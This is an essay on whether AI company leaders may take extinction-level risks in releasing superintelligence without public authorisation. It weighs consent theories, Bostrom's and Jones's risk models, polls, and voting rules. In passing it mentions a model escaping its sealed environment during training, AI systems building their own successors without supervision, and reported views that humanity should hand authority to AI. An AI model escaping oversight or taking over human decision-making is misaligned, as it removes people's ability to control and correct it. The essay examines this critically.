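Curing diseases is closer to the rescue than to the temple. But in the release case, everyone would face a one-in-five chance of death, including healthy people who don't want to take part. We admire people who risk their lives to save strangers, but we don't usually think anyone has a duty to do so at such odds, still less to risk their children's lives. Refusing would not be wrong, so there is no normative consent to the release.

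It is harder to say whether the eighty-year-old woman would be wrong to object to a ten-year delay. She could reasonably accept that her chance of a cure does not entitle her to endanger billions of others. But people like her would suffer most of the harm from the delay, and a leader who has consulted nobody has little standing to tell her she has a duty to accept it.

An emergency order to stop is the best case for such a duty. If an official has good evidence that a model is escaping during a training run and tells the company to cut the power, executives who refuse are much like Joe. Estlund uses normative consent mainly to defend democratic government. He thinks people would be wrong to refuse the authority of a reasonably fair system that tends to make just decisions. If he is right, people might also have a duty to accept a fair international body's rulings on AI, including some mistaken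 ones. A private company can't claim this kind of authority merely because no such body exists.

### Public demands for consent

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has objected to the companies' conduct by asking, "Did they ask us?" In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The ban would still require public buy-in to be lifted even if scientists declared the technology safe. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of professing respect for democracy while deploying dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

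The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic has consulted the public on a narrower question, working with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans help revise the principles that guide its AI model, Claude. Lovely considers this little better than market research, because the company decides what to do with the answers and never asks whether the system should exist. He also says the public would vote against building the technology, a separate claim that needs evidence from opinion research.

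Amodei says he would accept more than that exercise. When CBS asked him in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he might favour oversight or joint governance by several democratic governments. He was unsure about handing it over, and thought a joint arrangement would take years. Lovely objects that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. He compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who has built the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to governments having a say in its use. But Amodei says he wants several governments involved because a single one could abuse the technology, and that is a fair worry.

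Some critics doubt that people could consent even if a company asked them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that building superintelligence is an experiment on humanity to which nobody can give informed consent, because nobody can explain or predict what the system would do. If he is right, hypothetical consent is also a doubtful justification, since it depends on what people would accept if they had information that does not exist.

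This argument needs some qualification, because patients can validly consent to early drug trials whose results nobody can predict, as long as they understand how much is unknown. The public could in principle agree to a gamble with unknown odds too, though it could not withdraw from a release the way patients can usually withdraw from a trial.

### The dispute of November 2026

The public quarrel among AI leaders over handing decisions to AI systems began at Harvard in October. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry held this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they agreed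 it was good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November, as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

A week earlier, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described in *Handing over humanity* a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI lab. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. One conversation can't show how common the view is, though it matches Ball's description.

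In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions who said some employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also cited a company slide, several years old and made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

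The report connected this view to Amodei through his public remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI when lives and safety are at stake. He had also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But Mills also noted that Amodei had said people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

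Amodei replied on X the same day. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. According to Castro, he rejected letting AI govern society but in many cases favoured letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug. He also thought it might be necessary to slow or stop some uses, such as AI helping to build its own successors without enough human supervision. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* adds that he thought the case against autocracy applied equally to government by AI.

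*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei.

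Amodei's reply and the Axios report, which Axios stood by, could both be accurate. He described his own views, while the report's main claim was about some of his employees. "Free will" was a misleading phrase for the dispute, since the employees' reported view concerned authority over decisions. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction between governing and completing a task may reconcile most of those remarks with his reply, but it is less clear that it covers AI systems that decide how to distribute a society's resources, which looks a lot like governing.

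In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would protect human control, but if OpenAI chose them by itself, it would still be deciding for everyone.

### From "decides better" to "may decide"

Mills attributes to Amodei and others the view that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing disease or preventing disasters. Supporters argue, for example, that people should drive much less if self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers.

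Suppose self-driving cars kill a tenth as many people as human drivers do. That would give you a strong reason to use one, and might even justify a legislature in banning human drivers from some roads. But it would not entitle a car company to take over your steering remotely while you were driving to work. The safety record is a reason for you or the legislature to authorise the change, but the company still needs that authorisation.

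Cars are also an easy case because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. In the release case, even perfect forecasts from an AI system would not settle how to weigh the 80-year-old woman's interests against the 30-year-old man's.

Amodei's remark about humans staying in charge even if this leads to worse decisions contradicts the inference that whoever decides better is entitled to decide. If that inference fails for an AI system much wiser than any human, it also fails for a chief executive whose advantage over the public is far smaller. The chief executive could reply that he relies on what people would agree to, not on his own wisdom. But an AI system might also predict what people would agree to better than he can. People who reject rule by AI would probably still reject it if the system proved that every decision matched its predictions, and they could object to the chief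 executive on the same grounds.

A referendum in favour of rule by AI would be different, because people would actually have agreed to it. Many consent theorists would still call that agreement void. Estlund notes that a theory which honours every genuine choice would let people sell themselves into slavery, and that most major consent theorists avoided this by holding that some rights are inalienable. A permanent transfer of power to AI would also bind people who were not yet born when the vote took place. Believers in actual authorisation can therefore hold that nobody may give away certain powers.

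### Nobody can speak for humanity

A practical objection is that no institution can give the consent these critics demand. There is no world election, and the United Nations represents governments, many of them not freely elected. Asking eight billion people individually is impossible, and some would refuse.

If authorisation requires everyone's personal agreement, almost no government has it either. Few people have agreed to their country's laws, and the philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that, on a consent theory, hardly anyone is under political authority. The same standard would also forbid ordinary risks such as driving, which slightly endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to it.

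Defenders of actual authorisation can avoid these results by requiring only a decision by a body in which the people at risk have a fair say, directly or through representatives they can remove. Pedestrians have this kind of say over traffic law. This weaker requirement gives up part of the original idea, because people who lose a vote have not agreed to the result. But there is a good reason to give it up. As Estlund points out, letting one person block any proposal would protect existing arrangements even when they are unjust.

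The weaker demand is difficult to meet but not impossible. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. An agreement on AI would be much harder to reach, because AI is worth far more to those who build it than those chemicals were to their makers. Estlund warns against inferring "that's impossible" from "that will never happen". His example is dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy even though you will almost certainly never do it. If governments could agree on AI but don't want to, their reluctance does not give a company the authority to decide for them.

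Even if authorisation were impossible, a lab leader could still obey a rule against releasing the system without it, by not releasing the system. But the rule would then amount to a permanent ban, which would also affect everyone without anyone having authorised it.

### Why not building should be the default

Critics of actual authorisation can therefore say that it is biased towards delay. If the system could prevent many deaths, people will die because a company or government did not release it. About 60 million people die each year, or some 600 million over a ten-year delay. No system could save them all, but the woman of eighty could reasonably ask why a release needs her neighbours' consent when a delay does not need hers.

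Estlund thinks very little follows from the idea that people are naturally free and that anyone who wants power over them must therefore justify it. The idea may mean only that authority needs some moral basis, which could be something other than consent. It also provides no guidance about a company that wants to release a product, and it could even count against an official who wants to stop the release.

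A better answer, which also helps an official who blocks a release, is that killing people needs a much stronger justification than failing to save them. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, generally deny that this difference matters in itself. Even people who think it does may doubt that a company can withhold a finished cure without doing wrong.

Waiting also keeps more choices open. If the company waits a year, people can still decide to release the system, whereas after a disastrous release they can't decide anything. But the wait is irreversible for those who die during it, so this reason is much stronger for a delay of months than for one of ten years.

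Countries already use a default of this kind for medicines. A company generally can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, although some patients die while they wait. Legislatures adopted this rule and can change it, so the default has some authorisation. No comparable worldwide rule exists for AI, and a lab leader can't create one by himself. He may hold the system back while he asks governments and the public to decide. But if he settles on a ten-year delay without asking anyone, he too has decided for the eighty-year-old woman without her authorisation.

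## How much AI risk informed people would accept

A lab leader who appeals to hypothetical consent assumes that informed people would give one answer. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how much risk it would make sense for people to take, and pollsters have asked the public directly. Their results suggest that informed people might agree to go more slowly if they would lose little by it, but would disagree about a choice as stark as the release case.

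### Trading years of life against extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that people now alive might do well to accept a large risk of extinction from AI, a danger he had warned about for years. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI with the right goals could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building such a system to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart disease, while critics compare it to Russian roulette.

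His simplest model offers a choice between launching the system now and never launching it. Suppose people have L₀ years left on average without it and L₁ years if the launch succeeds, and let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or equivalently p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L₁, he assumes everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives about 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

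The arithmetic is correct, but it values a person's thousandth year as much as the coming year. Someone who valued years this way would be indifferent to a coin toss that doubled his remaining life on heads and killed him on tails. Bostrom concedes that few people would take that bet. One way to model their reluctance is to value a life by the square root of its length, so that a life four times as long is only twice as good. Other people may want some extra decades but see no value in further centuries.

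| How a person values the extra years | Calculation | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 1 − 40/1,400 | 97% |
| By the square root of total years | 1 − √(40/1,400) | 83% |
| Only the first 80 extra years count | 1 − 40/120 | 67% |
| Only the first 20 extra years count | 1 − 40/60 | 33% |

The square root is more cautious than the formulas Bostrom takes from health economics. His middle one would give a threshold of about 93%. But the differences between people grow when success is uncertain. Suppose a launch, if it killed nobody, had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise left lifespans unchanged. Even if two people agreed on every fact about the system, the one who counts every year equally should still accept a risk of up to 77%, while the one who uses square roots should stop at 33%.

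All of these thresholds are above 20%, so if the leader in the release case had to release the system now or never, all of these imaginary people would choose now. But the leader can also wait.

### The release case for different people

Waiting ten years cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but about 8% of the world's people will die in the meantime, at a rate of about 0.8% a year. An average person's chance of living to see a successful release is therefore 80% if the leader releases the system now and about 83% (0.92 × 0.90) if he waits.

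The average hides a sharp conflict. Suppose the man of thirty has a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years and the woman of eighty has a 50% chance, though hers may be higher because she has cancer.

| Person | Chance of dying within ten years | Chance of a good outcome if released now | Chance of a good outcome after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of thirty | 1% | 80% | 89% |
| Average person | 8% | 80% | 83% |
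| Woman of eighty | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| Average person at Bostrom's death rate | 22% | 80% | 70% |

People do better with an early release if their chance of dying within ten years is above one in nine. Americans reach that point at around sixty. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should usually want an earlier release than those who are comfortable and secure.

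To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, which is about three times the real figure. Death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply at the end, so a constant 2.5% rate has far too many people dying in the first decade. The last row of the table shows that this error reverses the answer for the average person in the release case.

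It also changes how long Bostrom's formula tells people to wait. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after it, p₀ the risk of launching today and r the speed at which safety research reduces that risk, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. In the release case p₀ is 0.2, and r is about 0.069 because the risk halves in ten years. With Bostrom's death rate the bracket comes to 0.78, so the leader should release the system immediately. With a rate of 0.8% it comes to about 2.1, and the leader should wait about eleven years. Neither constant rate is realistic over a whole lifetime, but the lower one is much closer to the truth over a decade.

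Bostrom's more elaborate models suggest that a short pause might be a compromise. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system exists, because researchers can then test it, and for many settings of the models he finds that the best policy is a pause of months or a few years. Suppose the risk in the release case fell from 20% to 12% in the first year. The woman of eighty would have about a 93% chance of surviving that year, so waiting would raise her chance of a good outcome from 80% to 82%. The man of thirty would have about an 88% chance, almost as high as after ten years. Both would then prefer a one-year pause to an immediate release. But nobody knows whether the risk would fall that quickly, and the leader's two estimates aren't enough to tell.

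### What the calculation leaves out

The table gives no value to the years before a release. This matters little if success brings 1,400 years of life, but a great deal if it brings only ordinary cures. Suppose the woman of eighty can expect ten more years as things are and twelve if an AI system cures her cancer. A release now would give her an average of 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 years, so even she would do better to wait. Whether she should want an early release therefore depends on a forecast about medicine that no one can make with much confidence.

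The calculation also assumes that people care only about themselves. The woman may have grandchildren and prefer to wait for their sake, while the man of thirty may have a dying mother and want the system sooner. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. They may on average, but the leader can't infer from that what either of them would agree to.

The case for caution is much stronger if future people count, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, whereas a ten-year delay would barely affect their number. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom deliberately set future people aside, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that factors he has not covered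 would affect which timing is best overall. Well-informed philosophers disagree about how much people who may never exist should count, and more facts about AI would not end that disagreement.

### Risking extinction for wealth

Bostrom's thresholds are high partly because people could gain longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk people should accept if the main benefit were greater wealth. In his first model, an AI system makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 10% and 1% figures to illustrate the trade-off.

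How much AI risk informed people would accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. When γ is above 1, her well-being also has an upper limit, however much she consumes.

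Jones starts from the estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times her annual consumption. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further growth. They should stop using the system once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In a second model, the system carries a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt it. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if the system only speeds up growth, and if it also halves death rates, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

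| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Total risk accepted on the way | Highest one-off risk, for growth only | Highest one-off risk, if death rates also halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 27% | 2% | 2% | 27% |

(For the one-off risks in the top row, Jones used a γ of 1.01.)

If the yearly risk in the first model is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the system at all, at any of these values of γ. Even for infinite wealth, cautious people should not accept much more risk. With a γ of 2, they should accept a one-off risk of only about 7%, because they would soon reach the ceiling.

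With a γ of 2, people in the release case should refuse even the 10% risk if success would only make them richer. If success would also double their lifespans, they should accept the 20% risk when the alternative is never to release the system. Informed people who value wealth and life in the same way could therefore disagree about whether anyone should ever release it, because they disagree about how much AI will do for medicine.

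Jones concludes, plausibly, that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones, since extra consumption is worth more to them. But his formula fails for the very poor. With a γ of 2, it implies that life has no value to someone who consumes a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, and negative value to anyone who consumes less. The farmer in Bangladesh may well consume less than that, and she would surely not agree that her life is worthless. Jones fitted the formula to Americans, so a lab leader can't use it to work out how much risk the farmer would accept.

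He also worries about who will make the decision. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, he observes that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. A leader with a γ of 1 might sincerely think that a 55-fold rise in living standards justified a one-in-three chance of extinction, and be quite wrong about whether other people would agree.

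### The taxi at the bridge

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, thinks AI companies have no right to take such gambles. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025, but notes that the driver at least asked his passengers first.

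The example is persuasive partly because five minutes is so little. If you have forty years left, a 1% chance of death shortens your expected life by almost five months, about 40,000 times the time you would save. If a relative were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, you might tell the driver to jump. Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. He thinks the greater stakes still call for more restraint, but the possible benefits are greater as well as the possible harms.

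The main difference between the taxi and Bostrom's operation is that a passenger who refuses gets home five minutes late, while a heart patient who refuses dies. The man of thirty is more like the passenger and the woman of eighty is more like the patient, which helps explain why each comparison convinces some people and not others. Bostrom's comparison has another drawback for lab leaders, since surgeons ask their patients before operating.

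The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the name "Faust parameter" to the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development, and he put his own at 2%. Häggström, who also discusses the parameter, declines to give a figure but says that his is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. Even if everyone chose 2%, they would have to agree on what it covered. If each new model were allowed a 2% risk, 35 releases at that limit would make extinction more likely than not, because the chance of surviving all of them would be about 49% (0.98³⁵).

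In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström doubts that ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and Bostrom notes that people can misunderstand their own interests. But a leader who answers the public that way is correcting people's judgment and no longer predicting what they would agree to.

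### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, published a poll at about the same time. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, which the institute described as the status quo. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% into 30% who thought people should never develop it and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it was safe. (Transformer is an AI news outlet whose publisher receives donations from the institute.)

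The Future of Life Institute is campaigning for a ban, so its interpretation of the poll needs some care. In its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who endorse fast, unregulated development. But the other 95% may include people who are undecided or who want fast development with rules.

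Polls by organisations that aren't campaigning on the issue also find that many Americans want AI companies to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

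Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options for what the country's AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose the strictest, to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% preferred to slow down. Seventy-three percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The 30% who wanted a halt were less than half the 64% in the institute's poll, perhaps because Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems instead of superhuman ones and offered a milder choice. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which is as close as any of these results comes to a public consensus.

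These figures partly support Garrison Lovely's claim that the public would vote against building the technology. A majority in the institute's poll opposed building superhuman AI before someone proves it safe, but fewer than a third would rule it out for good. The polls also covered only Americans, a small share of the people a release would endanger.

### Why a poll can't show what informed people would accept

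The leader's claim is about informed people, but a poll of people who don't know the relevant facts shows only what they think now. A majority for or against the release can't settle whether he is right, because learning the facts might change people's minds. A leader who prefers to wait ten years can't treat the AP-NORC result as informed consent to a delay either.

Information could move opinion either way. People could become keener on an early release after learning how many die each day of diseases that AI might cure, or more cautious after reading how a model escaped from its sealed environment at OpenAI. The pollsters' questions also left out what people would lose under each option. Most people in the Future of Life Institute's poll would presumably reject both options in the release case, because neither a 10% nor a 20% chance of extinction would count as "proven safe". But the pollsters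 didn't tell them that about 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait.

Experts' views may be a poor guide to what an informed public would think, because experts may differ from the public in more than knowledge. Elon University's *Poll: Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* describes a survey of 1,005 American adults in July 2025, which followed a canvass of several hundred experts on the same questions. The public was considerably more negative than the experts about AI's effect on curiosity, creative thinking and decision-making, and more of the public said they didn't know. The experts might be more optimistic because they know more, because optimists are more likely to become experts, or because AI makes experts' jobs more rewarding. The survey covered human abilities, so it gives no direct evidence about extinction.

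People who have thought about AI disagree widely about the risk of extinction. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, asked of people at a Harvard event on the subject before it began. These people had chosen to attend, and the question was worded slightly differently, so the gap doesn't show that either group is better informed, but it does suggest that a lot could depend on whose estimate the public hears.

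A better test would give a random group of people balanced briefings and time to discuss them before they answered. Somebody would still have to decide whether to tell them that the risk was 5%, 50% or unknown. In the release case, the leader would presumably supply his own figures, so the group's answer would be informed only if those figures were good.

Polls can still make the leader's claim harder to believe. If most people say they want AI companies to slow down, and he says they would support an immediate release if informed, he ought to name the facts that would change their minds and explain why. The polls matter more directly to anyone who thinks only actual authorisation counts, because they provide no evidence that the public has authorised a race.

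### When informed people still disagree

If everyone learned all the facts, accepted the leader's two estimates and still disagreed, the leader would need a rule for combining their answers to say what "humanity" would agree to. Different rules favour different options.

A unanimity rule would approve neither option, because the thirty-year-old man would veto the release and the eighty-year-old woman would veto the delay. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent to superintelligence would amount to a blanket ban, which even he finds a bit much. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

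If people voted only to improve their own chances, a majority would probably choose the delay, because most people alive are young enough to gain from it. But a vote gives the man's gain of nine percentage points the same weight as the woman's loss of 35. It would also leave out children, who have the most years to lose, unless their parents could vote for them.

Majorities can also contradict themselves when there are more than two options, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose the world divides into three equal groups:

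- Old people want a release now. If they can't have that, they would rather nobody ever released the system, since a release in ten years would endanger their grandchildren and come too late to help them.
- Young people who are hopeful about AI want to wait ten years, but would take a release now over none at all.
- Cautious people want no release ever, and otherwise want to wait.

Of three groups, two prefer a release now to no release, two prefer no release to waiting, and two prefer waiting to a release now. Each option loses to another by two to one. If people vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. Whether a leader is right that the majority would support his choice may depend on which alternative it is compared with.

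Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection compares the strength of individual objections without counting how many people share them. If success would bring very long lives, the woman of eighty has the stronger objection, because she would lose far more from a delay than the man of thirty would lose from an early release. The test would then favour a release that most people oppose. If success would bring only ordinary cures, she too does better to wait, so only his objection remains. The result also changes if an objection to being killed carries more weight than an objection to not being saved, as many people believe.

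The leader can't avoid the problem by asking which rule people would agree to. The man of thirty has reason to favour majority voting, which would probably give him the delay he wants, and the woman of eighty has reason to favour comparing objections, which might give her the release. They could set these reasons aside if they didn't know their ages, as Rawls imagined, but then the leader would rely on the agreement of people who don't exist.

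## How well decision-makers predict what others want

Even if informed people would agree on one answer about a release, a lab leader who relies on their agreement has to know what that answer is. A leader who owns no shares in the company and sincerely wants to do whatever people would choose still has to guess the choices of billions of people he has never met. Researchers don't seem to have tested AI executives on this, but they have tested politicians, senior people in government and business, and relatives who choose for patients. All of these groups often make mistakes, including people who know the other person well or whose careers depend on predicting correctly.

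### Relatives who choose for patients

A daughter deciding for her unconscious father has an easier task than a lab leader because she usually has to predict only whether one person she knows well would accept a particular treatment.

To find out how often proxies correctly predict what patients want, researchers describe imaginary medical situations to patients who can still speak for themselves and ask what they would want. They then ask each patient's proxy to predict the answers, and count how often the two agree. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, which covered 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the proxies were right 68% of the time. Neither being chosen by the patient nor discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made proxies more accurate.

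Random guessing would get about half the answers right if each question had two options. Always guessing the more popular answer would do better. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who predicts refusal for every patient will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) considered replacing relatives' guesses about a patient's wishes with a statistical prediction. Its rule assumed that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. In a preliminary test, this crude rule was about as accurate as the relatives. Later proposals would also use details such as the patient's age and religion.

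This suggests that a lab leader could predict strangers' choices without knowing them personally. But the rule depends on researchers having already asked many people about life-saving treatment. Pollsters have not asked people to choose between a 20% risk of extinction now and a 10% risk in ten years, so he has no comparable data to build a rule from.

### Politicians and their voters

Politicians have a strong incentive to know what the public thinks, since they can lose their seats if they misjudge it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans erred more. The statistician Thomas Lumley reported an early version of the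 finding in *They think they are representing you* (2013), in which right-wing politicians overestimated this support by nearly 20% on average.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators, above all when those legislators were Republicans too. A lab leader could make the same kind of mistake by judging the public from the people who write to him.

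Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, tested whether politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also overestimate how conservative the public is. They interviewed 866 politicians in person and compared their estimates with surveys of the public. Averaged over all the issues, 81% of the politicians overestimated how conservative the public was, ranging from 64% in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, to 92% in Canada. On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was.

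The American explanation mostly failed in these countries, because conservative citizens were not consistently more likely than liberal ones to have contacted a politician, except on pensions. Pilet and colleagues suggest other causes, such as lobbying by business groups and the greater attention politicians pay to richer and better-educated citizens, but they did not establish which of these matters.

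Some of the error may come from the way researchers ask the question. Most studies ask for a single number, whereas politicians tend to think of their constituents as several groups that want different things. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians both to place their average constituent on a left-right scale and to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The politicians overestimated conservatism in both tasks, but only half as much in the drawings. A lab leader might likewise predict better by thinking separately about the young, the old, the rich and the poor than by asking himself what humanity wants.

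### When your own opinion is good evidence

Dias and colleagues also noticed that politicians began their drawings with constituents whose views were close to their own. Psychologists call the habit of expecting others to resemble oneself social projection. It can lead people to overestimate how many others agree with them, which is called the false consensus effect. Lee Ross and colleagues named the effect in 1977, after experiments in which they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both the students who agreed and those who refused thought most others would make the same choice they did.

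Projection isn't always a mistake, because your own opinion is a small piece of evidence about other people's. Suppose you have no idea how many people favour a policy, so any share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. If you then learn the views of n people chosen at random, and k of them are in favour, your best estimate of the share in favour is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if the only opinion you know is your own, you should estimate that two-thirds of people favour a policy if you favour it, and one-third if you oppose it. Two sensible people's estimates could therefore differ by 33 percentage points merely because they disagree about the policy. If you have also seen a poll in which 400 out of 1,000 people were in favour, your own view should change your estimate by less than a tenth of a point. The rule also assumes that you are a random member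 of the public, which isn't true of the head of an AI company.

Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues (2023), in *Projection in Politicians’ Perceptions of Public Opinion*, used the same 866 interviews to measure how much politicians project their own opinions onto the public. Each politician gave an opinion on eight or nine policy proposals and estimated how many people supported each one. Politicians who totally agreed with a proposal estimated support among their own party's voters 24 points higher than those who totally disagreed did. The gap was about half as large for estimates of the general public's views.

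The table shows how often politicians in Belgium, Canada and Germany were right about which side most of the public was on.

| What most people thought | Politician guessed that most people agreed with him or her | Politician guessed that most people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed with the politician | 1,752 (right) | 578 (wrong) |
| They disagreed with the politician | 546 (wrong) | 609 (right) |

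Politicians' guesses about majority opinion were wrong 24% of the time when they matched the politician's own opinion and 49% of the time when they didn't. Projecting their own opinions onto the public worked well on average because most politicians agreed with most of the public on most of these proposals. When they held a minority view, projection misled them, and they misjudged the majority's opinion nearly half the time.

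Altogether, the politicians were right in 2,361 of 3,485 cases, or 68%. If they had always assumed that most people agreed with them, they would have been right 67% of the time. Anything else they knew about the public improved their accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they judged their own party's voters, they would have been right slightly more often if they had always assumed agreement.

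In Canada and both parts of Belgium, politicians were no better than ordinary citizens at avoiding the mistakes caused by assuming that others share one's views. German politicians were better at this than German citizens.

Warning people that they project their own opinions onto others doesn't seem to make them better at predicting what others think. In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* (Pereira 2021), officials who received such a warning projected less but were no more accurate. Sevenans and colleagues think the warning also made officials abandon correct guesses. A lab leader who distrusts his own opinion therefore still needs evidence about other people's opinions.

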